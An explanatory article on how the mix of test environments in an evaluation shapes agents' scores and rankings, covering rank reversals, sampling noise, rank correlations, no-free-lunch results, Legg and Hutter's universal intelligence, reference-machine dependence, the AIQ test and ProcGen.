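# How the distribution of test environments shapes which agents look capable

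## What a test distribution is and how it can reorder agents

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a program playing a video game, a robot controller, or a language model working through a coding job. Testers can't try an agent in every situation it might meet, so they give it a limited number of tasks and average the results. The tasks may come from a program that builds game levels, a random sampler of short computer programs, or people who write problems to a specification. Each source produces some tasks often and others rarely or never, and an agent's score depends partly on that mix. Two agents with different strengths can therefore swap ranks when testers switch sources, even though neither agent has changed.

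An *environment*, or task, is a situation in which an agent acts and receives a score. A *generator* is the program, procedure or group of people that produces a test's environments. The *test distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the generator produces each environment, or the set of weights testers use to average an agent's scores. The *aggregate score* is the agent's average score under that distribution.

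A driving test has all of these parts. One drive along one route is an environment, and the test centre that picks the routes is the generator. The test distribution is how often the centre sends candidates into town traffic and how often onto quiet country roads. A learner who is calm on country roads and nervous in traffic has a better chance at a rural centre than at a city one. If the reverse is true of another learner, which of them looks like the better driver depends on where they take the test.

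*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) describes the same parts for mazes. A few parameters set a maze's width, height, walls and goal, and a separate probability distribution determines how likely each maze is to appear. That distribution can match how common each kind of maze is, or it can be chosen to emphasize the mazes that matter most. The labels "easy" and "hard" may also refer to distributions. In the program-generated games that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes, each label covers a range of levels that still differ widely.

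### The gap between two agents

Suppose the tasks fall into n kinds, with shares p₁, p₂, … pₙ that add up to 1, and agent A averages a₁ on the first kind, a₂ on the second, and so on. Then

score of A = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ

The definition is an old one. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines the value of an agent over a set of environments as exactly this sum, and *AI Evaluation* (2014) treats the choice of the probabilities as a crucial step in designing a test of general intelligence. Subtracting the same sum for agent B gives

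lead of A over B = p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + pₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

If the tasks of each kind stay the same, changing the test's generator changes only the share of each kind. The bracketed terms don't change, because they depend on how the agents perform on each kind of task.

Suppose agent A solves 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, while agent B solves 70% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If 70% of the tasks are easy, A scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69 and B scores 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = 61. If only 30% are easy, A scores 41 and B scores 49. They tie at 55 when half the tasks are easy. More generally, if A leads by g points on easy tasks and trails by h points on hard ones, they tie when the easy share is h/(g + h). An agent with a large lead on one kind of task and a small deficit on the other therefore stays ahead in most mixes, but not all.

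Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, found such a pair among the best models on SQuAD, a reading test in which a model picks the answer out of a passage. Both models scored 90 on F1, which measures how far the words of a model's answer overlap with those of the correct one, but one seemed to do better on easy questions and the other on hard ones. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports tests of 15 language models on questions sorted by subject. Between Science and Art & Sports, 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%) changed order. That is a large share, though some of those pairs may have been nearly tied and changed order by chance.

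With three or more agents, one can lead overall without leading on any one kind of task. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, give an example with two specialists and a generalist. In terms of success rates, the specialists score 90% and 10% on two kinds of task, in opposite order, and the generalist scores 60% on both. If both kinds have equal weight, the generalist wins with an average of 60% to each specialist's 50%. If one kind has nearly all the weight, the specialist in that kind wins. *BenchScope* (2026) describes a real ranking of 4,576 language models by their average over six benchmarks, in which the overall leader came 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

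### When no distribution can change the order

Agent A stays level with or ahead of agent B under every test distribution exactly when A does at least as well as B on every task. If every bracket in the formula is zero or more, the sum can't be negative, because shares are never negative. Conversely, if B beats A on any task, a generator that produces only that task puts B ahead. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, proves a matching result about one agent's expected score over a finite set of tasks. The score is linear in the probabilities, so its lowest value over all distributions is the agent's score on its worst task. Applying the same argument to the gap between two agents' scores gives the condition above.

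Testers often have some idea of which mixes of tasks are reasonable. If they agree that between 55% and 80% of tasks should be easy, A in the example stays ahead of B throughout that range. The gap between the two agents changes linearly with the share of easy tasks, so testers only need to check the two ends of the range.

However, averages over categories can hide a failure of the condition. A can score 90% to B's 70% on easy tasks even if B solves some easy tasks that A fails. A new generator could keep the 70/30 split between easy and hard tasks, favour those particular easy tasks, and still reverse the order. The condition therefore has to hold for every group of tasks that the generator can reweight separately, and few pairs of similar agents are likely to meet it over hundreds of varied tasks. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, accepts that some changes of rank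 under new weights are mathematically inevitable, and argues that the size of these changes is informative. If one underlying ability drove success on all the tasks, the brackets would mostly share a sign and reweighting would rarely change the order.

### Sampling noise and distribution change

A reversal between two tests does not by itself show that the mix mattered, because scores also vary through *sampling noise*. Testers may draw different tasks from the same generator, and an agent that behaves partly at random may score differently on the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The standard error measures how far the score on such a draw typically lies from the population average. For pass/fail tasks it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number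 of tasks.

If A and B are each tested on their own random draw of 100 tasks from the distribution with 70% easy tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points for A's score, 4.9 for B's and 6.7 for the gap between them. A's true lead is 8 points, so B would score higher in roughly 12% of such tests. With 10,000 tasks each, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.67 points and B practically never scores higher. Miller also recommends giving both agents the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, which removes the noise they share. In this example, that reduces the standard error of the gap at 100 tasks from 6.7 points to 6.0, if the two agents' successes are otherwise independent.

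If the testers switch to a generator that makes 30% easy tasks and run 10,000 tasks, they will find B ahead by about 8 points, again with an error of about 0.7. The two results disagree because they estimate different averages. Running more tasks from the first generator would improve the estimate of the average under that generator, but not under the second. Testers who have labelled their tasks by kind, and have enough of each, can reweight old results to match a new distribution. They cannot do this for kinds of task that the first generator never produced.

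An analysis of leaderboard noise can leave open how models would rank on a different kind of task. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two models shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this figure is about 0.9 points too high, because the top scores on a noisy leaderboard tend to include some luck, and they place 13 models in a leading group that the data cannot reliably order. Their calculation assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one common distribution, so it applies to what would happen with 500 more tasks of the same sort. On a different sort of task, a model in the middle of that group could still be clearly the best or the worst of them.

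*New Report*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of the latter also include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Generalized accuracy depends on which questions count as similar, and neither figure estimates performance on a population with a different mix of questions.

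### How far two rankings agree

Two more agents make it possible to compare whole rankings. The last three columns of the table give scores under three test distributions.

| Agent | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Score, 70% easy | Score, 30% easy | Score, 20% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 69 | 41 | 34 |
| B | 70% | 40% | 61 | 49 | 46 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 51 | 39 | 36 |
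| D | 50% | 10% | 38 | 22 | 18 |

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of agents that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four agents make six pairs. Between the 70% and 30% columns, only A and B swap, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Between the 70% and 20% columns, A falls behind both B and C, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Tau can't go lower with these two kinds of task, because in each of the other four pairs one agent is ahead on both kinds.

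Spearman's rho is based on how many places each agent moves between the two rankings. With n agents and no ties, rho is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squares of those moves. In the first comparison, A and B each move one place, so S is 2 and rho is 0.8. In the second, A moves two places while B and C move one each, so S is 6 and rho is 0.4. Squaring makes rho more sensitive to one agent moving a long way. Both rho and tau run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Tau is easier to interpret because, without ties, the share of pairs that reversed is (1 − tau)/2. The 29.5% of reversed pairs in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* therefore corresponds to a tau of about 0.41.

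Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list, which is where most readers look. When *BenchScope* removed one of its six benchmarks, the new ranking had a tau of 0.946 with the old one, yet the leader dropped to fourth. A list of 4,576 models contains more than ten million pairs, and the leader's fall reversed only three of them. A low value can also mislead, if noise has reordered models with nearly equal scores. To see how much tau varies by chance, Kovatchev and Lease first ranked their models on 200 random subsets of the test. They then sorted the SQuAD questions into ten sets by difficulty, and seven sets produced rankings that differed from the overall one by more than chance would explain.

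### Score, ranking and threshold

A change of distribution can alter an agent's absolute score, its rank, or whether it passes a fixed threshold. Its rank and its pass/fail result can each change without the other. In the table, going from 70% to 30% easy tasks lowers every score by 12 to 28 points but reverses the order of only one pair, A and B. If the pass mark is 50, agents A, B and C all go from pass to fail, although B stays ahead of C. If the pass mark is 20, every agent passes under both distributions, although A and B swap places.

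Scores are often less stable than rankings. Allouah and Duchi recall that when researchers rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests with fresh data, accuracy shifted but the relative progress of the models largely held. Kovatchev and Lease found something similar on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When they sorted its items by how much the human labellers had disagreed, the models' scores varied with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, compared with 1.0 for random subsets, but only one ranking in ten changed significantly. They had only ten models on that test and suspect that the small number made the ranking look more stable.

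Rankings can hold while scores fall because anything that makes a task harder for both agents by the same amount cancels inside the bracket in the formula for the gap. It does not cancel when a score is compared with a threshold. Burden gives the example of one system that scores 80% and another that scores 50%. The first is probably better, but if the test consisted of trivially easy tasks, neither may be any good.

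Majumdar shows how changing the test distribution can make an agent fail a standard it previously met. Suppose the standard requires an agent to reach a set level on all but a tolerated fraction of tasks. If slightly more than that fraction of the probability moves onto a task the agent fails, the agent no longer meets the standard. Majumdar calls such shifts arbitrarily small, but the proof requires them to exceed the tolerated fraction. A very small shift can change the verdict only if the agent's failure rate is already close to the limit. For example, an agent that fails 1% of tasks under a standard that tolerates 10% still passes after any shift of up to 9% of the probability.

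Someone choosing between two agents needs the ranking, while a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, may depend entirely on whether a score crosses a threshold. Evidence about generators is relevant to at least one of the score, the ranking and the threshold verdict, but seldom to all three equally. A rank correlation between two sets of tasks is evidence about the ranking, and would be the same if every score had halved. A measured fall in one agent's success rate is evidence about its score, and also about the verdict if the threshold lies between the old value and the new one. Showing that two agents have switched places requires testing the second agent on the same two sets.

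## Environments drawn as random programs

Testers who distrust any particular mix of tasks might average over every possible task instead. If they weight all tasks equally, every agent gets the same average score. If they write each task as a computer program and give shorter programs more weight, agents' scores can differ, but their ranking can depend on the programming language the testers use.

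### Equal weight for every possible task

The no-free-lunch theorems give every task equal weight. Wolpert and Macready's 1997 version is about search. Each of a finite set of points has a hidden value, and a search method looks at one new point at a time to find the highest value quickly. A task is one complete assignment of values to points. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of drug design, where each point is a mix of chemicals and its value is the chance of recovery. Averaged equally over all possible assignments, no method does better than picking points at random, so a method that always moves towards lower values finds the maximum as quickly on average as one that moves towards higher values.

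A case with three points shows why. If each value is 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments. If a method looks at the first point and finds a 1, four assignments remain. Two of them have a 1 at the second point and two have a 1 at the third, so it makes no difference where the method looks next. The same holds for any number of points, because the values already seen carry no information about the rest. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the matching result for programs that learn to classify items from labelled examples. With k possible labels, every learner has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on new items, the same as random guessing.

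So each method leads on some tasks and trails on others, by amounts that cancel exactly. Unequal weights can have the same effect. Everitt and colleagues cite Igel and Toussaint's result that all methods tie on every measure of performance if and only if any two assignments that contain the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely.

A distribution like this is a strange choice for a test because it gives an agent almost no patterns to learn. With 1,000 points and two possible values there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits. Fewer than one assignment in a thousand therefore has a description more than 10 bits shorter than a full list of its values, and the rest look like coin flips. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence that tomorrow's sky will be blue rather than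 green. An agent gains nothing by learning from experience in such a test. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls theorems of this kind measure-relative, because they hold only under some ways of weighting the possible situations.

### More weight for simple tasks

The usual approach is to favour tasks with short descriptions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a task, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a *reference machine*, the programming language or universal computer that testers choose. The *universal distribution*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, gives each task a weight proportional to 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the weight. Up to a constant factor, testers would get the same distribution by feeding coin flips to the reference machine as a program and keeping whatever task came out. The idea formalises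 Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust.

Everitt and colleagues prove that when search problems are drawn as random programs, some search methods do better than others on average once there are enough points. They compare two tasks that each consist of a single 1 among zeros. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program can describe the task however many points there are. If it is at an arbitrary point, the program usually has to specify the position, which takes about 20 bits for a million points. The two tasks therefore have different weights even though they contain the same values, which violates the condition for all search methods to tie.

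When tasks are drawn as random programs, no method can beat random search by more than a constant factor. For every method, the expected number of looks needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the number of points, N, because tasks with a single 1 among zeros are simple to describe but hard to search. Specifying the position of the 1 takes about log₂N bits on top of a fixed overhead, so each of these N tasks has a weight of at least c/N for some constant c. Together they have a weight of at least c, however large N becomes. The zeros give no clue to where the 1 is, so any method needs (N + 1)/2 looks on average across an equal mix of these tasks. Its overall average is therefore at least c(N + 1)/2.

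That factor could still be enormous, because the constants may be tiny. Everitt and colleagues derive a related bound for any method that a computer can run. A program can simulate the method on every task and pick the one where the method does worst, so that task is never much more complex than the method itself and always has some weight. If the method's program is 100 bits long, the constant in the bound is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A bound that weak allows very large differences between methods on any search of practical size. For classification, Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner beats guessing under the universal distribution, but they describe the result as extremely weak. These theorems show that methods can differ under a simplicity weight, but they give little idea of how much.

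### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use the same weights to define the intelligence of any agent. They start from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that picks each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
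- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, possibly with some randomness.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

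This is an aggregate score like any other, except that it covers infinitely many environments and program length determines the weights. (The weights can add up to less than 1, but that scales every agent's score equally and doesn't affect the ranking.) An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer than another's has 1/1,024 of its weight. Legg and Hutter use IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has a small weight. Deep Blue can do nothing else, so it scores below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have produced the most reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, has the highest possible score. It always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward under the universal distribution. No computer can run AIXI exactly or calculate K in general, so the formula is a definition and can't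 serve directly as a test.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment that behaves in very elaborate ways but is trivially easy, because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They chose complexity because they wanted to reward agents for applying Occam's razor to the world around them, and an agent has to model that world before it knows which parts matter.

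Legg and Hutter's definition also depends on the reference machine. A program written for one universal machine can run on another through a compiler. If the compiler is 20 bits long, switching machines adds at most 20 bits to any environment's complexity. A 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Theorists often treat such a constant as negligible because it is small compared with the complexity of very long strings, but even a few bits can reorder agents. In the earlier example, agent A was stronger on easy tasks and agent B on hard ones. Suppose each kind of task is now a single environment, and the easy one takes 3 bits and the hard one 6. The easy one then has eight times the weight, and A scores higher. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, B scores higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that agents can change places, but expect the effect to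 be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

### How far the reference machine can change a score

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect is almost unlimited in the worst case. They consider any *universal prior*, a set of weights that gives every computable environment positive weight and adds up to no more than 1. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards and covers a slightly larger class of environments, but is otherwise the same. The proofs work because mixing an extra environment into a universal prior produces another universal prior, even if the extra environment gets nearly all the weight.

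To make a good agent look bad, they proceed as follows:

1. Find the first action the agent takes.
2. Build an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever.
3. Give this environment a weight of 1 − ε, where ε is some small number, and scale down all the original weights so that they share the remaining ε.

Every environment still has some weight, so this is a valid universal prior. If ε is 0.001, the agent now scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter apply this to AIXI, which had the top score under the original weights. The construction depends only on AIXI's first move, so it works equally well against any other agent with a fixed first move.

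Making an arbitrary agent look good takes more care. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", we can build an environment that behaves like the original mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. This environment gets a weight of 1/2, and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. An agent that follows the policy sees the same things in either case, so it never gets evidence about whether departing would end its rewards. If it departs, its expected reward is less than ε, because it can earn reward only if it is in the original mixture. Following the policy is therefore the best choice as long as the policy's expected reward is more than ε.

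Leike and Hutter can make ε small enough to extend this to every step that still matters after discounting. A policy of doing nothing then scores within any chosen margin of the maximum. They call these weights a dogmatic prior because the threat of punishment keeps even an ideally rational agent following an arbitrary policy.

Some reference machines again give every agent the same score. If only the first m steps count, there is a reference machine on which every program begins with m random bits that scramble the agent's actions, so the actions have no effect on the expected reward.

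The paper also proves that, for any policy, no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. So when a test includes all computable environments, no agent scores higher than another under every possible weighting of those environments, and ranking agents requires choosing the weights.

### What the result assumes and what it leaves standing

Leike and Hutter assume that any reference machine can be chosen, including one designed around a particular agent. They describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural and suggest that the results could guide a search for natural ones. One idea is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from some standard machine. The dogmatic prior easily meets the requirement in one direction, since with ε at 0.001, programs for the standard machine need only about 10 extra bits to run on the dogmatic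 one. In the other direction, the compiler has to contain the favoured policy, so a length limit would exclude machines built around complicated policies before it excluded one built around "do nothing". This rule also doesn't specify which machine is standard. Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the probability distribution this required does not exist.

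In the proofs, the agent also gets no practice before the test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expected very powerful agents to do well under any reference machine if they could first train on samples from it. For example, an agent that had fallen into the trap for AIXI's first move once during practice could choose a different move in the test. Practice makes a strong learner's score depend less on the reference machine, but it doesn't help an agent that cannot learn.

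With a fixed reference machine, the measure still gives every agent a definite score. The problem also does not extend to pure prediction, where an agent only has to guess the next symbol in a computable sequence. Leike and Hutter note that changing the machine then changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guesses, while an agent that never tries an action may never learn what it would have led to. Agents can reduce their dependence on the initial weights by exploring more. One such agent, BayesExp, approaches the best achievable average reward in every computable environment, whichever machine is used to set its weights. To do so, it has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. Its guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it gives testers no way to rank agents on a test of limited length.

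### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

The theory doesn't settle whether rankings change much between reference machines that nobody has rigged. Legg and Veness built a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), partly to find out. AIQ estimates universal intelligence by drawing random programs, running the agent in the environment each program produces, and averaging the rewards. The scores need no further weighting because short programs already come up more often. Many programs can produce the same environment, and all of them contribute to how often it appears.

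The choice of language matters here too. Legg and Veness explain that a language like Lisp, which is built around lists, would make environments with list structures more common, while a logic language like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. They chose BF, a minimal language with eight symbols for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. It is easy to sample from because nearly any string of symbols is a valid program. They made several additions and restrictions:

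- A ninth instruction writes a random symbol, so that environments need not be deterministic.
- The program can read the agent's past actions, and its first two outputs are the reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and an observation.
- One random bit decides whether all rewards switch sign, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of zero.
- The testers discard programs that exceed 1,000 computing steps in a turn, or that contain no instruction to read or no instruction to write.

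Each of these rules changes the test distribution a little, so the AIQ samples from a filtered and adapted version of the universal distribution.

The researchers tested six agents. Random acts at random. Freq usually repeats whichever action has given the highest average reward, ignoring what it observes. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each situation. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead. Except for the slow MC-AIXI, each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs per test. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected, from lowest to highest: Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI. In shorter runs, all the learning agents scored lower. MC-AIXI no longer ranked highest, because its complex model takes longer to learn, but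 the other agents stayed in the same order.

Legg and Veness then changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, enlarged the observations, swapped the positions of reward and observation, and raised the computing limit. They report that the results stayed qualitatively the same. These are all small modifications to one language, and Legg and Veness describe their evidence about reference machines as a single data point.

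### Attempts to reproduce the AIQ results

Ondřej Vadinský, at the University of Economics in Prague, repeated the experiments with freshly sampled programs and reported the results in the slides of a talk, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016). In the original setting with 5 symbols and 100,000 steps, the best scores of Freq and the three Q-learners were 1.0 to 1.1 points below the originals, with margins of error of 0.7. MC-AIXI was 4.3 points below its original score, with a margin of error of 1.8, though the original paper does not list the settings used for that agent. The six agents ranked in the same order as in the original experiments.

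The changed settings gave a less reassuring picture.

| Change to the test | Legg and Veness | Vadinský |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5 | Qualitatively the same | Order changes; every agent except Freq declines as symbols increase |
| Larger observations | Qualitatively the same | Order holds except for MC-AIXI |

More symbols also mean more possible actions for a learner to try. MC-AIXI suffered most. Vadinský suggests a reason that has little to do with the language itself: the agents' settings may have been too closely tuned to the 5-symbol version. He tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI, which averaged 47.5 points, and sorted them into groups whose averages ranged from 26.8 to 51.9. An agent tuned for one test distribution can therefore lose its rank under a similar one even if the underlying method is just as good. Retuning it for each version would check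 this. In the published article, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. He adds that the differences it finds between agents are small, possibly because the environments are not complex enough.

The length of a run also affects the comparison, as it did for MC-AIXI. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared Q-learning with Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation, two newer methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training, but their scores differed widely with little training, and the two newer methods started lower.

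The AIQ experiments show that a ranking of agents can stay the same with a new sample of programs and some changes of format, but that increasing the number of actions alone can change it. All the experiments use BF, so they don't show how the same agents would rank in environments written in a different language. The extreme reversals that Leike and Hutter constructed are possible in principle, but these experiments don't indicate how close ordinary languages come to producing them.

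### A prototype test for people and machines

In Valencia, José Hernández-Orallo led a separate effort to develop tests that humans, animals and machines could all take. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed the general design in *Measuring universal intelligence*. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a simplified version on 20 people and a Q-learning program.

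Each environment was a small set of connected cells. Two computer-controlled characters, Good and Evil, moved among the cells in fixed repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively. The test-taker could see everything but did not know which character was which, and had to learn where to go. A test had seven environments, with 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 steps each, for a total of 350 steps. Human test-takers saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull would have identified Evil. Random behaviour had an expected reward of zero, and no action could trap the test-taker in permanent reward or permanent punishment. The rule against traps excludes the kind of environment on which Leike and Hutter's proofs rely. Rankings can still depend on how the remaining environments are weighted, since two agents can have different strengths within them.

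On a scale from −1 to 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the humans, who were university staff and doctoral students, averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). The reported statistics imply that its standard error was roughly 0.03, so the data are compatible with a modest lead for either side. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not regard Q-learning as very intelligent and took the result as a sign that the test was not general enough. Everyone agrees that the humans are more intelligent than this simple algorithm, but the test failed to measure that difference.

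The algorithm had an advantage because the researchers had chosen its settings from 400 combinations, trying each in 1,000 sessions on random environments of the same general type, while the people came to the test without practice. Legg and Veness, commenting on this work, suspect that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than humans. Under either explanation, the tie depended on the particular tasks and preparation, and a different generator could plausibly have put the humans well ahead.

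### Simplicity or difficulty

Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues put much of the blame on the universal distribution. They argue that it gives high probability to very simple environments with very simple patterns and leaves almost no room for rich interaction. The mathematics supports the first claim, because the weights have a finite total, so some finite list of environments holds 99% of it and everything more complex shares the remaining 1%. In Legg and Veness's sample, almost 40% of the usable programs had 10 symbols or fewer, and the researchers found that those with fewer than 5 did not produce very interesting environments. But a substantial share had 20 symbols or more, and by a length of about 30 many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them. How trivial a simplicity-weighted test is depends on the programming language and on which programs the testers discard.

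The Valencia experiment is weaker evidence for the objection than it might seem. It used one environment of each size from 3 to 9 cells, so the smallest ones did not dominate. Good and Evil also followed fixed patterns and never reacted to the test-taker. This was the researchers' simplification, not a consequence of the universal distribution, and it may explain the lack of rich interaction.

The proposed alternative is to choose tasks by difficulty. In the C-test, an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, test-takers continued sequences of increasing complexity, and their results were added up across the levels so that the simplest problems could not dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced the universal distribution with an adaptive one that moves towards a level of complexity suited to the agent, so a strong agent spends little time on tasks it is certain to solve.

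This requires a way to tell how difficult a task is, and complexity is an imperfect guide. An environment can be complex but easy, like Legg and Hutter's elaborate one that always gives the full reward, or simple but hard, like the search for a single 1 among zeros. Legg and Hutter suggest that a task is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, but finding that solution may be harder than writing the task. Complexity is also hard to measure. According to Legg and Veness, working out the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than 2 trillion programs. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used a substitute that is easier to compute, the compressed length of the characters' movement pattern. Scores fell as this length rose, with a correlation of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for humans, so it accounts for about 20% of the variation in the algorithm's scores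 and 7% of that in the humans'. The people differed from one another and could apply what they learned in one environment to the next, which may explain part of this difference, but a scale that fits one kind of agent better than another is an unreliable basis for comparing them.

Later proposals also use complexity, but in other ways. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues present an open-ended test of increasing complexity, based on the same mathematics, and apply it to leading AI models. Pereyda (2025) proposes measuring the complexity and similarity of a benchmark's domains to correct for the bias that arises when testers combine domains without considering either.

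Testers who sample by difficulty must also decide how much each level counts. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues considered it more urgent to find distributions that favour environments where intelligence can show its full potential, and listed gradual acquisition of knowledge, social abilities and environments that react to the agent. Those are judgements about which abilities matter, and a simplicity weight was supposed to make them unnecessary.

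## Procedurally generated games: ProcGen and XLand

The designers of most generators in practical use pick a kind of task, such as a maze or a platform game, and let a program vary the details, rather than generating random programs. They therefore decide directly which abilities earn a high score. ProcGen (2020) and XLand (2021) are two large suites of this kind. Researchers first tested them on neural networks that learned from scratch by trial and error. Those agents' scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments are still among the clearest on how the choice of levels affects a result.

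### How ProcGen makes a level

ProcGen is a set of 16 simple video games that Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI. In one game a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, in another a fish eats smaller fish, and in a third the player crosses busy roads and a river. The program generates each level from a *seed*, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. Changing the seed usually changes the layout, the artwork and the positions of enemies and objects. In every game the agent sees a small colour image and chooses among 15 actions.

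The program also contains the designers' decisions about which kinds of levels are common and which are rare. Mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, with all sizes equally likely. In the road-crossing game, levels with many lanes of traffic also tend to have many lanes of river.

Each game has an easy and a hard setting, which amount to two test distributions. According to *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the hard setting uses larger worlds and more objects. Cobbe and colleagues recommend different amounts of training for the two settings.

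| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels, when testing generalisation | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| Graphics-processor time per game | about 3 hours | about 24 hours |

Cobbe and colleagues combine the 16 games into one score by putting each game on a scale from about 0 to 1 and averaging the results with equal weight. Zero is the score of an agent trained without being able to see the screen, and 1 is roughly the highest achievable score. The scales differ between the easy and hard settings. In the maze game, the agent that couldn't see earned 5 of the 10 available points on easy levels and 4 on hard ones, so a score of 0.5 stands for different raw results in the two settings.

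In tests of generalisation, an agent trains on a limited set of levels and then plays levels from the full range. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the full range includes the training levels, and leaves them out of its own tests. Leaving them out should make little difference to the average score, because the supply of levels is nearly infinite. Either way, the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels. In *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers of a 2020 ProcGen competition distinguish this kind of generalisation from coping with a change of domain, which ProcGen's standard test doesn't measure.

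### Training on a fixed sequence of levels

To show why varied levels matter, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one fixed sequence of easy levels per game. Every attempt began on the first level and continued through the sequence until the agent failed. Agents trained in roughly the same way on Atari games, long a standard test. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth.

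The researchers then tested the same agents on levels in random order, and their scores fell sharply. The agents had learned almost nothing that applied to the game's levels in general, although the training scores alone would have suggested that they were learning to play. The same program had made all the levels, but the fixed sequence concentrated almost entirely on about 20 of them, while the random test drew from everything the program could produce.

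The experiment didn't compare different training methods, so it is strong evidence about scores but not about rankings.

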